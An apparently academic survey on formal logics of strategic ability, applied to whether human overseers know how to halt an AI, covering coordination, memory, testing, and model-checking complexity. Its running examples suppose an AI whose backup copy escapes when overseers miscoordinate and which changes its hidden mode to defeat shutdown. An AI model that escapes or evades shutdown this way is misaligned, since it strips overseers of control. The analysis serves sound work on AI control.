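The kind of group knowledge that matters depends on whether the group can talk. Jamroga and Ågotnes illustrate this with a gang of robbers. If the robbers can discuss their plans first, distributed knowledge matters. If they have to coordinate without that discussion, each should be able to identify the same winning strategy, know that the others can identify it, and so on, which looks like common knowledge. Jamroga and Ågotnes conclude that no single notion of collective knowledge fits every case.

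But even common knowledge that a plan works may not be enough to halt the AI if there are two such plans. Suppose the AI runs as a main copy and a backup, and both overseers can see everything about it. Each overseer can cut off one copy per step, and any copy still running after the first step escapes. Under plan 1, L cuts off the main copy and R cuts off the backup. Under plan 2, they swap. Both plans halt the AI, but if L follows plan 1 and R follows plan 2, both cut off the main copy and the backup escapes.

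There is no hidden state here, so all the halting formulas in the table above are true. It is common knowledge that scheme 1 works and that scheme 2 works. L still can't tell from this what to do, because L should cut the main copy only if R will cut the backup, and R should cut the backup only if L will cut the main copy.

Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2017), in *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions*, study games of this kind, partly because of concerns about how ATL defines joint ability. In one of their examples, two cars meet on a narrow street, and each driver can swerve left or right. They assume that purely rational players ignore the names of the options and of the players. Swapping the names "main" and "backup" in the shutdown example leaves the game unchanged, so any purely rational argument for one scheme supports the other equally. If both overseers reason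 alike and independently cut the main copy with the same probability p, they succeed with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2.

Goranko and colleagues also describe three robbers who get separated before they can agree on how to steal a cake. They can enter through the front door, which takes Casper's crowbar, or through a dark basement, which takes Jonathan's lantern. Either way they need Jesper's ladder. They can still coordinate by reasoning alone. Casper should go to the front door because he is no use in the basement, and Jonathan should go to the basement because he is no use at the front door. Jesper then succeeds wherever he goes. An engineer could apply this to the two copies by giving L a control that cuts only the main copy and R one that cuts only the backup, which leaves just one scheme.

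Talking also solves the problem if the overseers settle on a rule. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) considers two agents who must agree on a value. One starts with 0 and the other with 1, and they reliably tell each other their values. One agent then picks the smaller or the larger number without announcing the result. The paper proves that the result is common knowledge exactly when that agent's strategy is. Similarly, two overseers may know that L prefers scheme 1 and R prefers scheme 2 but not know whose preference will prevail.

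Talking over an unreliable line may fail. If L sends "I'll cut the main copy" and the message may get lost, L will want a confirmation before acting, and R will then want to know whether the confirmation arrived. No number of messages gives them common knowledge, a difficulty computer scientists call the Two Generals' Problem. Agreeing on a scheme beforehand, while the line still works, is much easier.

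ATL does not account for any of this. *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* attributes the omission to an assumption, apparently built into ATL and the related coalition logic, that partners can communicate perfectly. The paper adds an operator for what partners can achieve when they cannot share strategic information. Unless somebody has checked that the overseers in a shutdown procedure can reach each other, it is safer to interpret "the overseers can halt it" using this operator.

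### What merging groups does to their know-how

Logics of coalition know-how describe what happens when groups combine. Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, use three operators for a group C. K[C]φ means that C has distributed knowledge of φ. S[C]φ means that C has a strategy to bring about φ in one step. Kh[C]φ means that C *knows how* to do so:

The members of C have a combination of actions, one for each member, that, whatever everybody else does, leads to φ from every state they cannot rule out by pooling their information.

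The main axioms about know-how are these:

- **Strategic truth:** Kh[C]φ → S[C]φ. A group that knows how to do something is able to do it.
- **Strategic negative introspection:** ¬Kh[C]φ → K[C]¬Kh[C]φ. A group that lacks know-how can find this out by pooling its information.
- **Epistemic cooperation:** Kh[C](φ → ψ) → (Kh[D]φ → Kh[C∪D]ψ), if C and D have no members in common. If C knows how to ensure that φ leads to ψ, and D knows how to bring about φ, then together they know how to bring about ψ.
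- **Epistemic determinicity:** Kh[C](φ → ψ) → (K[C]S[∅]φ → Kh[C]ψ). A group can rely on anything that it knows will happen however people act.

Together with the standard laws of knowledge and a few further axioms, these form a complete system, which means that every formula true in all models of this kind has a proof.

The cooperation axiom also implies that if group C knows how to cut off the main copy and group D knows how to cut off the backup, then C and D together know how to cut off both. This is because each group's actions succeed whatever the other group does. The groups must not overlap, because a person in both might have to do two different things at once.

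It also follows that adding people to a group never destroys know-how: if C is part of D, then Kh[C]φ → Kh[D]φ. To prove this, Naumov and Tao start from φ → φ, which is always true, so the newcomers trivially know how to ensure it. They then use the cooperation axiom to combine this with what C already knows how to do. The result assumes an ideal group that pools everything without effort, so it may not hold for a real committee.

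Merging can also create know-how that neither group had, as it does for L and R. How much it creates depends on who joins. In one of Naumov and Tao's models, three agents choose between two options by majority vote, so any two can control the outcome. In one state, agents a and b know that they have a winning vote but not which vote it is, because they cannot rule out another state that needs the opposite one. Agents b and c are also uncertain about the state, but the same vote wins in both states they consider possible, so they know how to win. A rule that any two of three overseers can halt a system therefore gives every pair the same power, but some pairs might not know how to use it.

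### When one party knows and another acts

The consulting example from the previous section becomes a problem of group knowledge when the company hires two consultants. In Jamroga and Ågotnes's market, one consultant can recognise an oligopoly, and the other can recognise a bad market. When the market is in a third condition, good for small and medium firms, neither consultant can identify the right strategy alone. If they pool their information, they can rule out the other two conditions and tell the company what to do.

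An AI developer and the business that deploys its system may be in a similar position. Suppose the developer, M, sees the left digit of the mode, while the deployer, P, sees the right digit and is the only one who can press the switches. P doesn't know how to halt the system. But M can say, "Press the switch that starts with 0 and ends with the digit you see." This makes 𝕂ₘ⟨⟨P⟩⟩F halted true, even though M can't tell which switch P will press. M could write the instruction down without seeing what P sees, as long as M knows the left digit at the time.

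*Second-Order Know-How Strategies*, by Naumov and Tao (2018), has an operator for this relation between groups. We can write it as Kh[C, D]φ, which means that group C knows how group D can achieve φ. In the paper's example, a car and a truck approach a crossing, and buildings hide another car whose driver has missed a stop sign. The first car and the truck can avoid a collision if both accelerate, but neither knows this. A self-driving car on another road can see the danger, so it knows how they can avoid the crash.

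In this logic a strategy is a single action for each member of D, so M's conditional instruction does not count as know-how. With only its own information, M considers modes 00 and 01 possible, and no single switch works in both. Only M and P together know how P can halt the system. The statement "the developer knows how the deployer can halt it" is therefore true in one logic and false in the other, so readers need to know whether the instruction depends on something the deployer has to observe.

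The cooperation axiom for this operator requires only that the two groups that act have no members in common, so the same experts can advise both. Another axiom, K[A]Kh[B, ∅]φ → Kh[A, ∅]φ, concerns outcomes that nobody can avoid. If A knows that B knows such an outcome is coming, then A knows it too. The axiom would fail if ∅ were replaced by a group that must act, because a deployer may know that the developer knows how to halt the system without knowing which switch to press.

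Developers and deployers are themselves groups of people. *Logic of (Common or Distributed) Knowledge* (2025) describes a logic that can express what is common knowledge between two teams once the members of each team have pooled their information.

### Plans that take several steps

A shutdown often takes more than one action. *Distributed Knowing How* (Liu and Wang, 2025) extends group know-how to plans with many steps and distinguishes three sources of group action. Some actions require the group as a whole, such as two people carrying a heavy couch around a corner. Others belong to individual members, who may act in turn, as when one mathematician knows how to prove a lemma and another knows how to prove a theorem from it. Members may also act independently at the same time.

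Their closest parallel to the four-mode panel is a patient with two illnesses. One doctor knows about the first illness but is unsure about the second, and the reverse is true of the other doctor. The right treatment for each illness depends on whether the patient also has the other, so neither doctor knows how to treat even the illness they are sure of. After they pool their information, both know what to do.

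For Liu and Wang, a group knows how to achieve a goal if it has a strategy that it knows will finish and succeed, and if it will know at the end that it has reached the goal. The second condition is useful for shutdown because ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted can be true even if the overseers would never find out whether the system had halted. As in the one-step logic, a larger group knows how to do everything that its subgroups know how to do. A group that knows how to reach a position where it will know how to halt the system also already knows how to halt it.

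The cooperation axiom, however, fails for two reasons. The first is timing. If one team can cut off the main copy in one step and another needs three steps to cut off the backup, the main copy may have restarted by the time the backup is cut off. The second is that two actions may be impossible to combine, like opening and closing the same door. So two teams that have each rehearsed their half of a shutdown would still have to rehearse it jointly to show that they can do the whole of it together.

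### When there is no time to talk

One objection is that pooling knowledge doesn't help if it takes longer than the emergency lasts. The self-driving car's warning is useless if it arrives after the crash, and AI agents may act much faster than people can confer.

The objection is correct about the formula 𝔻ₗᵣ⟨⟨L,R⟩⟩F halted, which is true in mode 01 however long L's message takes to reach R. To account for the delay, a modeller has to include the message in the model. Suppose the system escapes after n steps unless somebody halts it, a message takes d steps to arrive, and pressing a switch takes one more. L and R can then be sure of halting the system only if d + 1 ≤ n. The delay is harmless in the original four-mode model only because a system in that model never escapes by itself.

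If the message may come too late, R has to decide whether to wait for it. R already knows one digit, so if the AI picked its mode at random, an immediate guess succeeds half the time. Let q be the probability that the system escapes before the message arrives. Waiting succeeds with probability 1 − q, so R should wait if q is less than 1/2 and guess if it is more. If R knows exactly when the system will escape, R can do even better by waiting until the last possible step and guessing only if no message has come.

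A late message can also do harm. If the AI can change its mode, the left digit may have changed by the time R hears about it, and R will then press the wrong switch with full confidence. Overseers of such a system have to keep sharing what they see. *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions* (2015) gives a similar principle, that a coalition that shares its knowledge can keep something true only if the coalition knows it is true now and can still have the same ability at the next step.

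Still, much of what overseers need to share does not depend on the system's current state. They can decide who presses the switch, which scheme to use and what each signal means long before an emergency. They can share the current digits only when the time comes, but they don't need a message to do so if they can see each other act. Sierra Miranda and Studer show how this works in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. A player's hint to one partner can also tell a second partner something if the second partner knows the player's strategy. The player can rely on this only if the player knows that the second partner knows it. L could signal the left digit to R in the same way, for example by raising or lowering a lever that has no other function, but only if they had agreed on the code beforehand.

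The objection is therefore strongest against organisations that plan to work out who knows what after something has gone wrong. It is weakest against the two-dial panel, where L and R never need to pool their information.

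## An operator who can test the system and remember the result

The overseers in the last section got the information they lacked from each other. An operator working alone may be able to get it by testing the system and remembering the result. In the earlier example of the switch panel with a dark display, a wrong press was final and H did not know how to halt the system.

### Three kinds of test

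Give H a fourth action, "test", which turns the display on for good and changes nothing else. H can now follow a simple rule:

- If the display is dark, test.
- If it shows 1, press switch 1.
- If it shows 2, press switch 2.

This rule is a uniform strategy, because it prescribes the same action in both dark states. It halts the system in two steps from either mode, so H has subjective ability. H also has this ability at the start, before the AI picks a mode, because H can wait for the pick and then test.

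Suppose the reading lasts for only one step and the switches are locked while it shows. The display then goes dark and the switches unlock, with the AI still in the same mode. An operator who reacts only to what is in view must do the same thing every time the display is dark. Pressing switch 1 fails in mode 2, pressing switch 2 fails in mode 1, and waiting achieves nothing. Testing fails too, because the operator sees the reading, forgets it, and keeps repeating the test forever.

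An operator with a memory has no such trouble. Bulling and Jamroga (2013), in *Comparing variants of strategic ability*, define the difference. A *memoryless* strategy, like those on the panel so far, depends only on the current state. A *perfect-recall* strategy is a function from histories to actions, where a history is the sequence of states so far. It is uniform if

s(h) = s(h′) whenever h and h′ have the same length and look the same to the agent at every position.

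The histories "mode 1, reading 1, mode 1" and "mode 2, reading 2, mode 2" end in states that look the same to H. But H can distinguish their middle states, so a uniform perfect-recall strategy may prescribe switch 1 after the first history and switch 2 after the second. H therefore knows how to halt the system.

Bulling and Jamroga give the example of a man at a shooting gallery. A rubber duck sits in one of two closed cells. He can open them briefly to look, but they close again before he can shoot. He is too tired after a long party to remember what he saw, so he doesn't know how to hit the duck.

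In a third version, the AI can change mode while the reading shows. H may remember a reading of 1, but the system may be in mode 2 by the time the switches unlock. Testing again gives the AI another chance to change, so H does not know how to halt the system, with or without a memory.

Limiting the AI to a single change would not help. Suppose the AI stays in mode 1 for now, so every test shows 1. If H's strategy is to keep testing as long as the readings stay the same, the AI can keep running by never changing. If H's strategy is to press a switch after, say, the fifth reading, the AI can change or not change during that reading, whichever makes the press wrong. The AI doesn't need to know H's strategy, because the halting property requires that strategy to succeed on every path.

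If the display always showed the current mode and the switches were never locked, H could press the right switch at once, however often the AI had changed before. H needs information that is still correct when H presses the switch, which is one reason to monitor deployed models continuously rather than test them once.

H lacks subjective ability whether they trust the reading or guess blindly, but trusting the reading can be much more likely to succeed. If the AI changes mode at random during a reading with probability c, an operator who trusts the reading succeeds with probability 1 − c. For c = 0.1 that is 90%, compared with 50% for a blind guess.

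### Fixed plans and plans that branch

Most of the logics so far build know-how out of separate parts, such as "there is a strategy" and "H knows". Another tradition, which grew out of automated planning, treats "knows how" as a single operator. It began when Yanjing Wang (2015), in *A Logic of Knowing How*, introduced the formula Kh(ψ, φ), read "the agent knows how to achieve φ given ψ". The many-step group logic of Liu and Wang descends from it. The formula is true when

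*There is* a sequence of actions that, from *every* state where ψ holds, *always* runs to its end and leaves the agent in a state where φ holds.

In conformant planning, the agent has to settle on the whole sequence of actions in advance and can't change it on the way. Strong executability is the condition that the sequence always runs to its end. *Satisfiability for Knowing How over Linear Plans is NP-complete* (2026) explains it as a guarantee that the agent can perform the next action at every step, however the earlier actions turned out.

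In Wang's example, a person knows only that they are at one of two places on a floor plan. Moving right and then up leads to safety from both places. Moving up first fails from one of them, and moving right twice fails from the other. The person knows how to reach safety without knowing which place they are in.

Wang (2016), in *A logic of goal-directed knowing how*, adds an example with the same structure as the dark panel. A patient has a symptom with two possible causes, and there is a medicine for each, but the wrong medicine kills. A doctor who knows the cause can cure the patient. A responsible doctor who knows only the symptom cannot claim to know how. For the panel, this gives

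Kh(mode 1, halted) ∧ Kh(mode 2, halted) ∧ ¬Kh(mode 1 ∨ mode 2, halted)

where ∨ is "or". H knows how to halt the system given either mode, but not given only that it is in one of them.

These models contain no relation between states that look alike. Instead, the condition ψ describes everything the agent has to allow for. Kh(ψ, φ) is therefore true everywhere in a model or nowhere, regardless of whether ψ holds at the moment. *Beyond knowing that* (2016) defends this with the case of a chef, who knows how to cook Chinese dishes given the ingredients and facilities but may not have them right now. Similarly, "the operators know how to halt it, given that it is within reach" can be true of a system that escaped yesterday. A safety assessor would want the local version Wang suggests, in which the agent must also know that ψ holds now.

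Adding the test that leaves the display on does not make Kh(mode 1 ∨ mode 2, halted) true. "Test, then press switch 1" fails in mode 2, and "test, then press switch 2" fails in mode 1. Longer sequences fail too, because the first switch pressed is the same in both modes and so is wrong in one of them. H needs a plan in which the choice of switch depends on the test result.

Fervari, Herzig and colleagues (2017), in *Strategically Knowing How*, developed a logic that allows for this. They put the relation between lookalike states back into the model and let the plan branch on what the agent can tell apart. An agent knows how to achieve φ if the agent has a uniform strategy, made only of actions that the agent can certainly perform, for which two things hold:

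- Every way of carrying it out comes to an end after finitely many steps.
- Wherever it ends, φ holds in every state that looks like the final one.

Liu and Wang's group logic uses the same two conditions. In Fervari and colleagues' example, a doctor wants to cure a patient's pain but doesn't know whether the patient has an allergy. If the patient doesn't have the allergy, pills are certain to work and surgery is not an option. Surgery is certain to work for a patient who has the allergy, but pills may do nothing. The doctor can test for the allergy and then choose between pills and surgery, and so knows how to cure the pain. Without the test, the doctor would know that some treatment works, but not which one.

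On this definition, H knows how to halt the system when the test leaves the display on. So two logics of knowing how give opposite results for the same panel and operator, and the one that allows branching is clearly the better match for a person who can read a display. Fixed plans are still useful for checking instructions that someone must carry out without feedback.

Both logics overstate what people know how to do in one respect. Wang points out that an agent counts as knowing how to reach a goal whenever a good plan exists among the actions the agent knows about, even if the agent has never worked the plan out. The same is true of subjective ability, so under both logics an operator who could find the right procedure after a week's thought already counts as knowing it.

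### A wrong press that does no harm

Go back to the panel without any test, and change the table so that a wrong press does nothing. Now consider the sequence "press switch 1, then press switch 2":

- From mode 1, switch 1 halts the system, and switch 2 leaves it halted.
- From mode 2, switch 1 does nothing, and switch 2 halts the system.

One fixed sequence works from both modes, so Kh(mode 1 ∨ mode 2, halted) is true. (Strictly, this also requires that H can still press switch 2 once the system has halted. If the panel locked at that point, the sequence would not always run to its end, and H would need a plan that branches: stop if the system has halted, otherwise press switch 2.)

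H still knows nothing about the mode before the first press, but a wrong press is no longer final. On the panel with a working display, a wrong press was final, but H knew how to halt the system because H could see which press was right. H is helpless only when the mode is hidden and a wrong press is irreversible, so an engineer needs to remove only one of these problems.

A harmless wrong press also serves as a test, because if the system is still running after H presses switch 1, it must have been in mode 2. Bulling and Jamroga describe two robots that push a carriage around a ring of three positions, where each robot is unable to tell one pair of positions apart. They can bring the carriage to a chosen position and keep it there only if they have memory. One robot then pushes for three steps while the other waits, and they work out where they are from what they see on the way.

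H also needs memory to use the panel. Without it, H would press switch 1, see a dark display and a running system, and press switch 1 again. A fixed sequence avoids this because each step's position determines which switch to press. In Fervari and colleagues' logic, a plan can depend only on how things currently look to H, so the modeller has to add a state such as "mode 2, switch 1 already tried" that H can recognise.

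This table compares the versions of the panel by asking whether H has subjective ability to halt the system when the AI has picked its mode and the display is dark:

| Version of the panel | H has no memory | H has perfect recall |
|---|---|---|
| No test, wrong press final | No | No |
| Test whose reading stays | Yes | Yes |
| Test whose reading vanishes before H can press | No | Yes |
| The same, but the AI can change mode during the reading | No | No |
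| No test, wrong press harmless | No | Yes |

Trying 100,000 switches in turn, at one press per second, takes H almost 28 hours in the worst case. H "knows how to halt the system" throughout, because "eventually" sets no deadline.

The result also depends on whether the AI can change mode between presses. If it can, it may be in mode 2 when H presses switch 1 and in mode 1 when H presses switch 2. No strategy then guarantees a halt, so ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted is false even for an operator with perfect recall. But an operator who chooses a switch at random each time has an even chance of halting the system with every press, whatever the AI does. After ten presses, the chance that the system is still running is 1 in 1,024. Judging the system by the formula alone is therefore much too pessimistic for practical purposes. If a wrong press is final, however, H has only a single even chance of halting the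 system.

A wrong press can do damage and still leave H able to halt the system. Suppose that it takes a hospital's computers offline for one step. "Press switch 1, then press switch 2" still halts the system from either mode, but from mode 2 the first press takes the hospital offline. Wang therefore extends the know-how operator to Kh(ψ, χ, φ), which means that the agent knows how to achieve φ given ψ while maintaining χ, as in knowing how to get rich without breaking the law. *Achieving while maintaining* (2016) studies a logic of know-how with such constraints on the intermediate steps. If χ is "the hospital is online", H doesn't know how to halt the system while maintaining χ.

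The goals also have to be achievable by the same plan. Fervari and colleagues remark that someone may know how to get drunk and know how to drive without knowing how to drive when drunk. Similarly, an operator may know how to halt a system and how to preserve its logs without knowing how to do both together.

### When the steps do not add up

It seems obvious that if H can reach a state from which H can halt the system, then H can halt the system. In plain ATL this is one half of a law that unfolds "eventually" step by step:

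⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted ↔ halted ∨ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted

The law makes it possible to plan for a distant goal by finding a good first move and then a good continuation. Most algorithms for checking ATL formulas rely on it. An earlier section mentioned that it fails for uniform strategies. Bulling and Jamroga worked out which direction fails for which kind of ability:

| Kind of ability | If H can move to a state where H can halt the system, H can halt it now | If H can halt the system, it is halted already or H can move to a state where H can still halt it |
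|---|---|---|
| Full information | Holds | Holds |
| Objective, no memory | Fails | Holds |
| Objective, perfect recall | Fails | Holds |
| Subjective, no memory | Fails | Fails |
| Subjective, perfect recall | Holds | Fails |

The test with the vanishing reading shows how the middle column can fail for subjective ability. Suppose H has no memory and the display is dark. H can test and see a reading. If the reading is 1, H knows that the system is in mode 1, and the memoryless strategy "press switch 1 whenever the display is dark" is sure to halt it. If the reading is 2, the same strategy with switch 2 is sure to halt it. Either way, H can reach a state with subjective ability in one step. But H doesn't have that ability now, because any strategy H adopts now must prescribe a single action for the dark display, and no single action works.

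The definition rules out memory within a strategy but lets H choose a new strategy based on what H sees, and the new strategy then carries that information. If H sees a 1, decides to press switch 1 when the display goes dark, and sticks to that decision, H has in effect remembered the reading.

Fervari and colleagues' logic closes this loophole. It has the law KhKhφ → Khφ, the single-agent form of the earlier principle for groups: if you know how to reach a position where you would know how to achieve something, you already know how to achieve it. The law holds even though their strategies also depend only on how things currently look, because their definition considers all the lookalike states at every step of the plan, whereas Bulling and Jamroga's considers them only at the beginning. So in this logic an operator without memory who is looking at a 1 does *not* know how to halt the system,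 because one step later, for all the operator can tell, the system might be in mode 2. This verdict fits an operator who can't hold on to an intention even for a moment, while Bulling and Jamroga's fits one who can.

For objective ability, the law in the middle column fails even with perfect recall, because the ability can appear by waiting, as on the original dark panel. In Bulling and Jamroga's example, a second player hides the duck, and recall doesn't help the man because he never sees where the duck goes. They add that without memory, this law fails for objective ability only in models with more than one agent, and in the panel example the other agent is the AI.

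Other laws fail as well. In plain ATL, if some path keeps a condition true for ever, all the agents together can follow it. This doesn't hold for agents without memory, even for objective ability. Bulling and Jamroga's example is an absent-minded husband whose wife will be angry if he doesn't kiss her in the morning and suspicious if he kisses her twice. A safe path exists, but he can't follow it because he doesn't remember whether he has kissed her yet. An operator without memory likewise couldn't follow a shutdown procedure with an instruction like "press once and then leave the button alone".

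### An operator who has to start again

The oddest result, in the last column of the table, is that even with perfect recall, an operator who has subjective ability to halt the system may apparently lose that ability by carrying out the plan. Suppose H's test works only once and H is looking at a 1. H can halt the system by waiting until the display goes dark and then pressing switch 1. One step later the display is dark, and H remembers the 1 and is about to press the right switch, but the formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted is now false.

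It is false because ATL evaluates each ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ from the current state alone. An agent using a perfect-recall strategy remembers only what has happened since that strategy began, so when one ability formula is nested inside another, the agent starts the inner task with no memory of the outer one. Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici, in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*, consider this counterintuitive and study a version with "truly perfect recall", which evaluates formulas on whole histories instead of single states. In that version, H can still halt the system after the display goes dark. They prove that the change significantly affects subjective ability, but not objective ability or agents with full information. It also makes checking harder, and the general problem is already undecidable under perfect recall.

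The requirement that humans can halt the system at every point of its operation, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted, is a nested formula. Read in the standard way, it requires H to be able to halt the system at each moment without using anything learned before that moment. This is too strict for an operator who ran the test an hour ago and remembers the result, but about right for one who has just come on shift and whose predecessor left no notes. For the new operator, whether the panel meets the requirement depends on whether the predecessor wrote down the result.

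## Checking a halting property by machine

The switch panel has few enough states to check by hand, but a realistic model can have millions, and checking it takes a computer. To confirm that the human operator, H, knows how to halt a system, an algorithm must find one uniform strategy under which every path from every state H considers possible reaches "halted". This is much harder than checking whether H could halt the system with a full view of it.

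### Working backwards from "halted"

With full observation, the algorithm starts with the states in which the system has already halted. It adds every state where H has an action that leads into this set whatever the AI does. It then repeats the step with the larger set until there is nothing left to add. The result is a *fixpoint*, a set that another round would leave unchanged, and it contains exactly the states in which ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted is true. On the switch panel, where the AI first picks a mode, the rounds go like this:

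| Round | States added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Halted | The system has already halted |
| 1 | Mode 1, mode 2 | Switch 1 works in mode 1, and switch 2 works in mode 2 |
| 2 | Start | The AI can only move to mode 1 or mode 2, and both are in the set |
| 3 | None | Every action in "out of reach" leads back to the same state |

Every round except the last adds at least one state, so the process soon ends. Its running time is at most proportional to the number of transitions in the model times the length of the formula. The algorithm therefore runs in polynomial time, and doubling the number of transitions about doubles the running time.

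This computation doesn't depend on what H can see. When the display goes dark, the table stays the same, and the algorithm still returns "yes" at the start and in both modes. The error occurs in round 1, where the algorithm treats the two modes separately and uses a different switch for each, a strategy H can't follow without knowing the mode.

Adding lookalike states only as a group, and only if one action works from all of them, fixes the algorithm on the dark panel but not on the earlier panel where a test reading disappears before the switches unlock. On the dark panel, round 1 then adds nothing, and the algorithm correctly answers "no". On the other panel, as explained earlier, a memoryless H who sees a reading of 1 has a uniform strategy that works, but the repaired algorithm doesn't find it. It can't add the two dark states, because no single action works in both, so it never gets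 back to the state in which H sees the 1.

### Guessing a strategy and checking it

An exact algorithm has to consider whole strategies. Pilecki, Bednarczyk and Jamroga, in *Synthesis and Verification of Uniform Strategies for Multi-Agent Systems*, start from a procedure by Schobbens for memoryless agents:

1. Guess a uniform strategy for H.
2. Remove every transition that the strategy rules out.
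3. Check whether all the remaining paths reach "halted".

The check has to start from every state H considers possible. A modeller can arrange this by adding a first move in which the environment picks one of those states.

The third step is quick, but a real computer can't guess, so it has to try one strategy after another. If H has 4 actions and can tell 20 situations apart, there are 4²⁰ uniform strategies, which is more than a trillion. Pilecki and colleagues reduce the number by ignoring what a strategy prescribes in states it never reaches. They also leave an action open until the search reaches a state that needs one. In the worst case, the number of strategies is still exponential.

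Checking a single halting formula in this way is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. Here the proof is the strategy, which the operators could also use as their stop procedure. In general, a "no" has no proof that is as easy to check.

For the whole language, in which one ability formula may contain another, the problem is Δ₂ᵖ-complete. A problem belongs to Δ₂ᵖ if a computer could solve it in polynomial time using an oracle that instantly answers any NP question, where later questions may depend on earlier answers. The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F halted means that humans can halt the system at every point. To check it, the computer would query the oracle about each state, mark the states where H has a halting strategy, and then check that play can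 never leave the marked states.

Designers might also ask which controls to add. In *I Would If I Could*, Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026) extend ATL with operators for granting and revoking agents' actions. With full observation, checking the effect of a given change still takes polynomial time. Deciding whether some change of limited size would make a formula true is NP-complete.

In *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them*, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023) start with a winning strategy for an agent with full observation and repair it step by step, reducing the number of states the real agent cannot tell apart but in which the strategy prescribes different actions. Their algorithm always returns some strategy if a winning full-observation one exists, and it sometimes finds a perfect one where other methods fail. On the dark panel, however, it could at best settle on one switch,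 which fails in one of the two modes, so a "pretty good" strategy is a poor basis for a stop procedure if a wrong press cannot be undone.

### Overseers who remember

With perfect recall, H can react to infinitely many possible histories, so the computer can no longer list all the strategies. For a single operator, the algorithm instead builds a new model whose states are sets of old states, each containing every state H considers possible after some history. A model with n states has at most 2ⁿ such sets, so the new model is finite and the backward computation works on it.

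On the panel with the vanishing reading, H starts with the set {mode 1, mode 2}. The test gives a reading of 1 or 2, which narrows the set to {mode 1} or {mode 2}. The display is dark in all three sets, but the new model distinguishes them because H remembers the reading. Each of the two smaller sets has a switch that works, so the algorithm correctly finds that H knows how to halt the system. However, the algorithm's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the model.

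For several overseers who see different things, the problem is *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every model. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2017), in *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall*, trace this to a result by Peterson, Reif and Azhar about games in which players on the same team have different information. One set of possible states is no longer enough to describe the situation, because what one overseer should do depends on what the other has seen and on what the other expects the first to do. These layers can keep growing as the history gets longer. People can still solve particular models, including the earlier one in which two overseers each see one digit of the mode.

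The problem becomes decidable again if the coalition's members pool their observations. In *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall* (Dima, Enea and Guelev, 2010), a "virtual supervisor" receives every member's observations and tells each member only what to do, so the coalition acts like one agent. A goal may come true at different times along histories that look the same, so the agents may be unable to tell when they have reached it, and the algorithm has to track this separately. This complication doesn't arise for shutdown if the overseers can see that the system has halted.

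The problem is also decidable when the overseers form a hierarchy, in which each sees at least as much as those below. A control room is such a hierarchy if the shift leader sees everything the operators see. The overseers with one digit each do not form one, because neither sees what the other sees. Berthon and colleagues also note that agents with bounded memory are no harder to check in principle than agents with none. For example, a modeller can include the contents of a fixed-length logbook in the state, although this makes the model larger.

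### Yes, no or unknown

Since exact checking takes so much computation, *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski, 2017) replaces the formula with two others that take less computation to check. H certainly knows how to halt the system if the first, the *lower bound*, is true, and certainly doesn't if the second, the *upper bound*, is false. If the lower bound is false and the upper bound is true, the answer is "unknown".

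The upper bound is the backward computation with full observation. For H to know how to halt the system, this computation must succeed from every state H considers possible, because H can't halt the system with a partial view if H couldn't halt it with a full one.

The lower bound is harder to get right. *Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2015) tested a simple version that works backwards from the goal, using actions that work in every state the agent can't tell apart. It was much faster than exact checking, but its answers showed no correlation with the agents' real abilities. One flaw is that it starts from every state where the goal is true, even if the agent can't tell that it's true. If a halted system looks just like one that has escaped and stopped responding, the simple version returns "yes" in the halted state, even though H can't rule out that the system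 has escaped.

Jamroga and colleagues therefore start only from states where H *knows* that the system has halted. They also let H keep following a strategy inside a group of lookalike states for as many steps as needed. This helps if, for example, a shutdown takes one step in one mode and two in the other, and H sees no difference in the meantime. With several overseers, the groups overlap, so a plan for one group could conflict with a plan for another. The algorithm avoids this by joining overlapping groups into one, which gives the larger set used to define common knowledge.

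For a single overseer, both bounds take time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. On the panel with a memoryless H, they give these answers:

| Situation | Lower bound | Upper bound | Answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode 1, display working | True | True | Yes | Yes |
| Mode 1, display dark | False | True | Unknown | No |
| H sees a 1 that will vanish | False | True | Unknown | Yes |
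| Out of reach | False | False | No | No |

The limitation in the second row is serious for shutdown. The method returns "no" only if H considers some state possible from which even full observation would not help. The dark panel has no such state, so the method can't detect that H doesn't know which switch to press. An assessor should treat "unknown" as a failed check until someone has searched the strategies.

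The longer version of the work, *Approximate Verification of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and colleagues, 2019), points out that a "yes" guarantees a strategy that the agents can work out afresh at any stage, without remembering that they have been following it. A colleague who took over halfway through the shutdown, without any notes, would still know how to finish it. The third row gets no "yes" because H's strategy depends on having seen the 1, and a newcomer looking at the dark display would not know which switch to press.

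### What the experiments found

The 2017 experiments used a model of voters under pressure from a coercer, and the last few tricks of bridge games played with small decks. In the bridge models, the question was whether the declarer, who can't see the opponents' cards, has a strategy that is sure to win. In a harder variant, the declarer is absent-minded and doesn't notice which cards the others have played until the end of each trick. For comparison, the researchers ran exact checks with MCMAS, an established model checker, and stopped them after 48 hours. The table shows some of the larger models:

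| Model | States | Time for both bounds | Conclusive answers | Exact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four voters, strategy exists | 50,625 | 24 seconds | 100% | Over 48 hours |
| Bridge, 16 cards | 534,722 | 3 minutes | 100% | Over 48 hours |
| Bridge, 20 cards (one deal) | 2,443,467 | 77 hours | 100% | Over 48 hours |
| Absent-minded declarer, 8 cards | 774 | Under 1 second | 90% | Over 48 hours |
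| Absent-minded declarer, 12 cards | 51,865 | 32 seconds | 80% | Over 48 hours |

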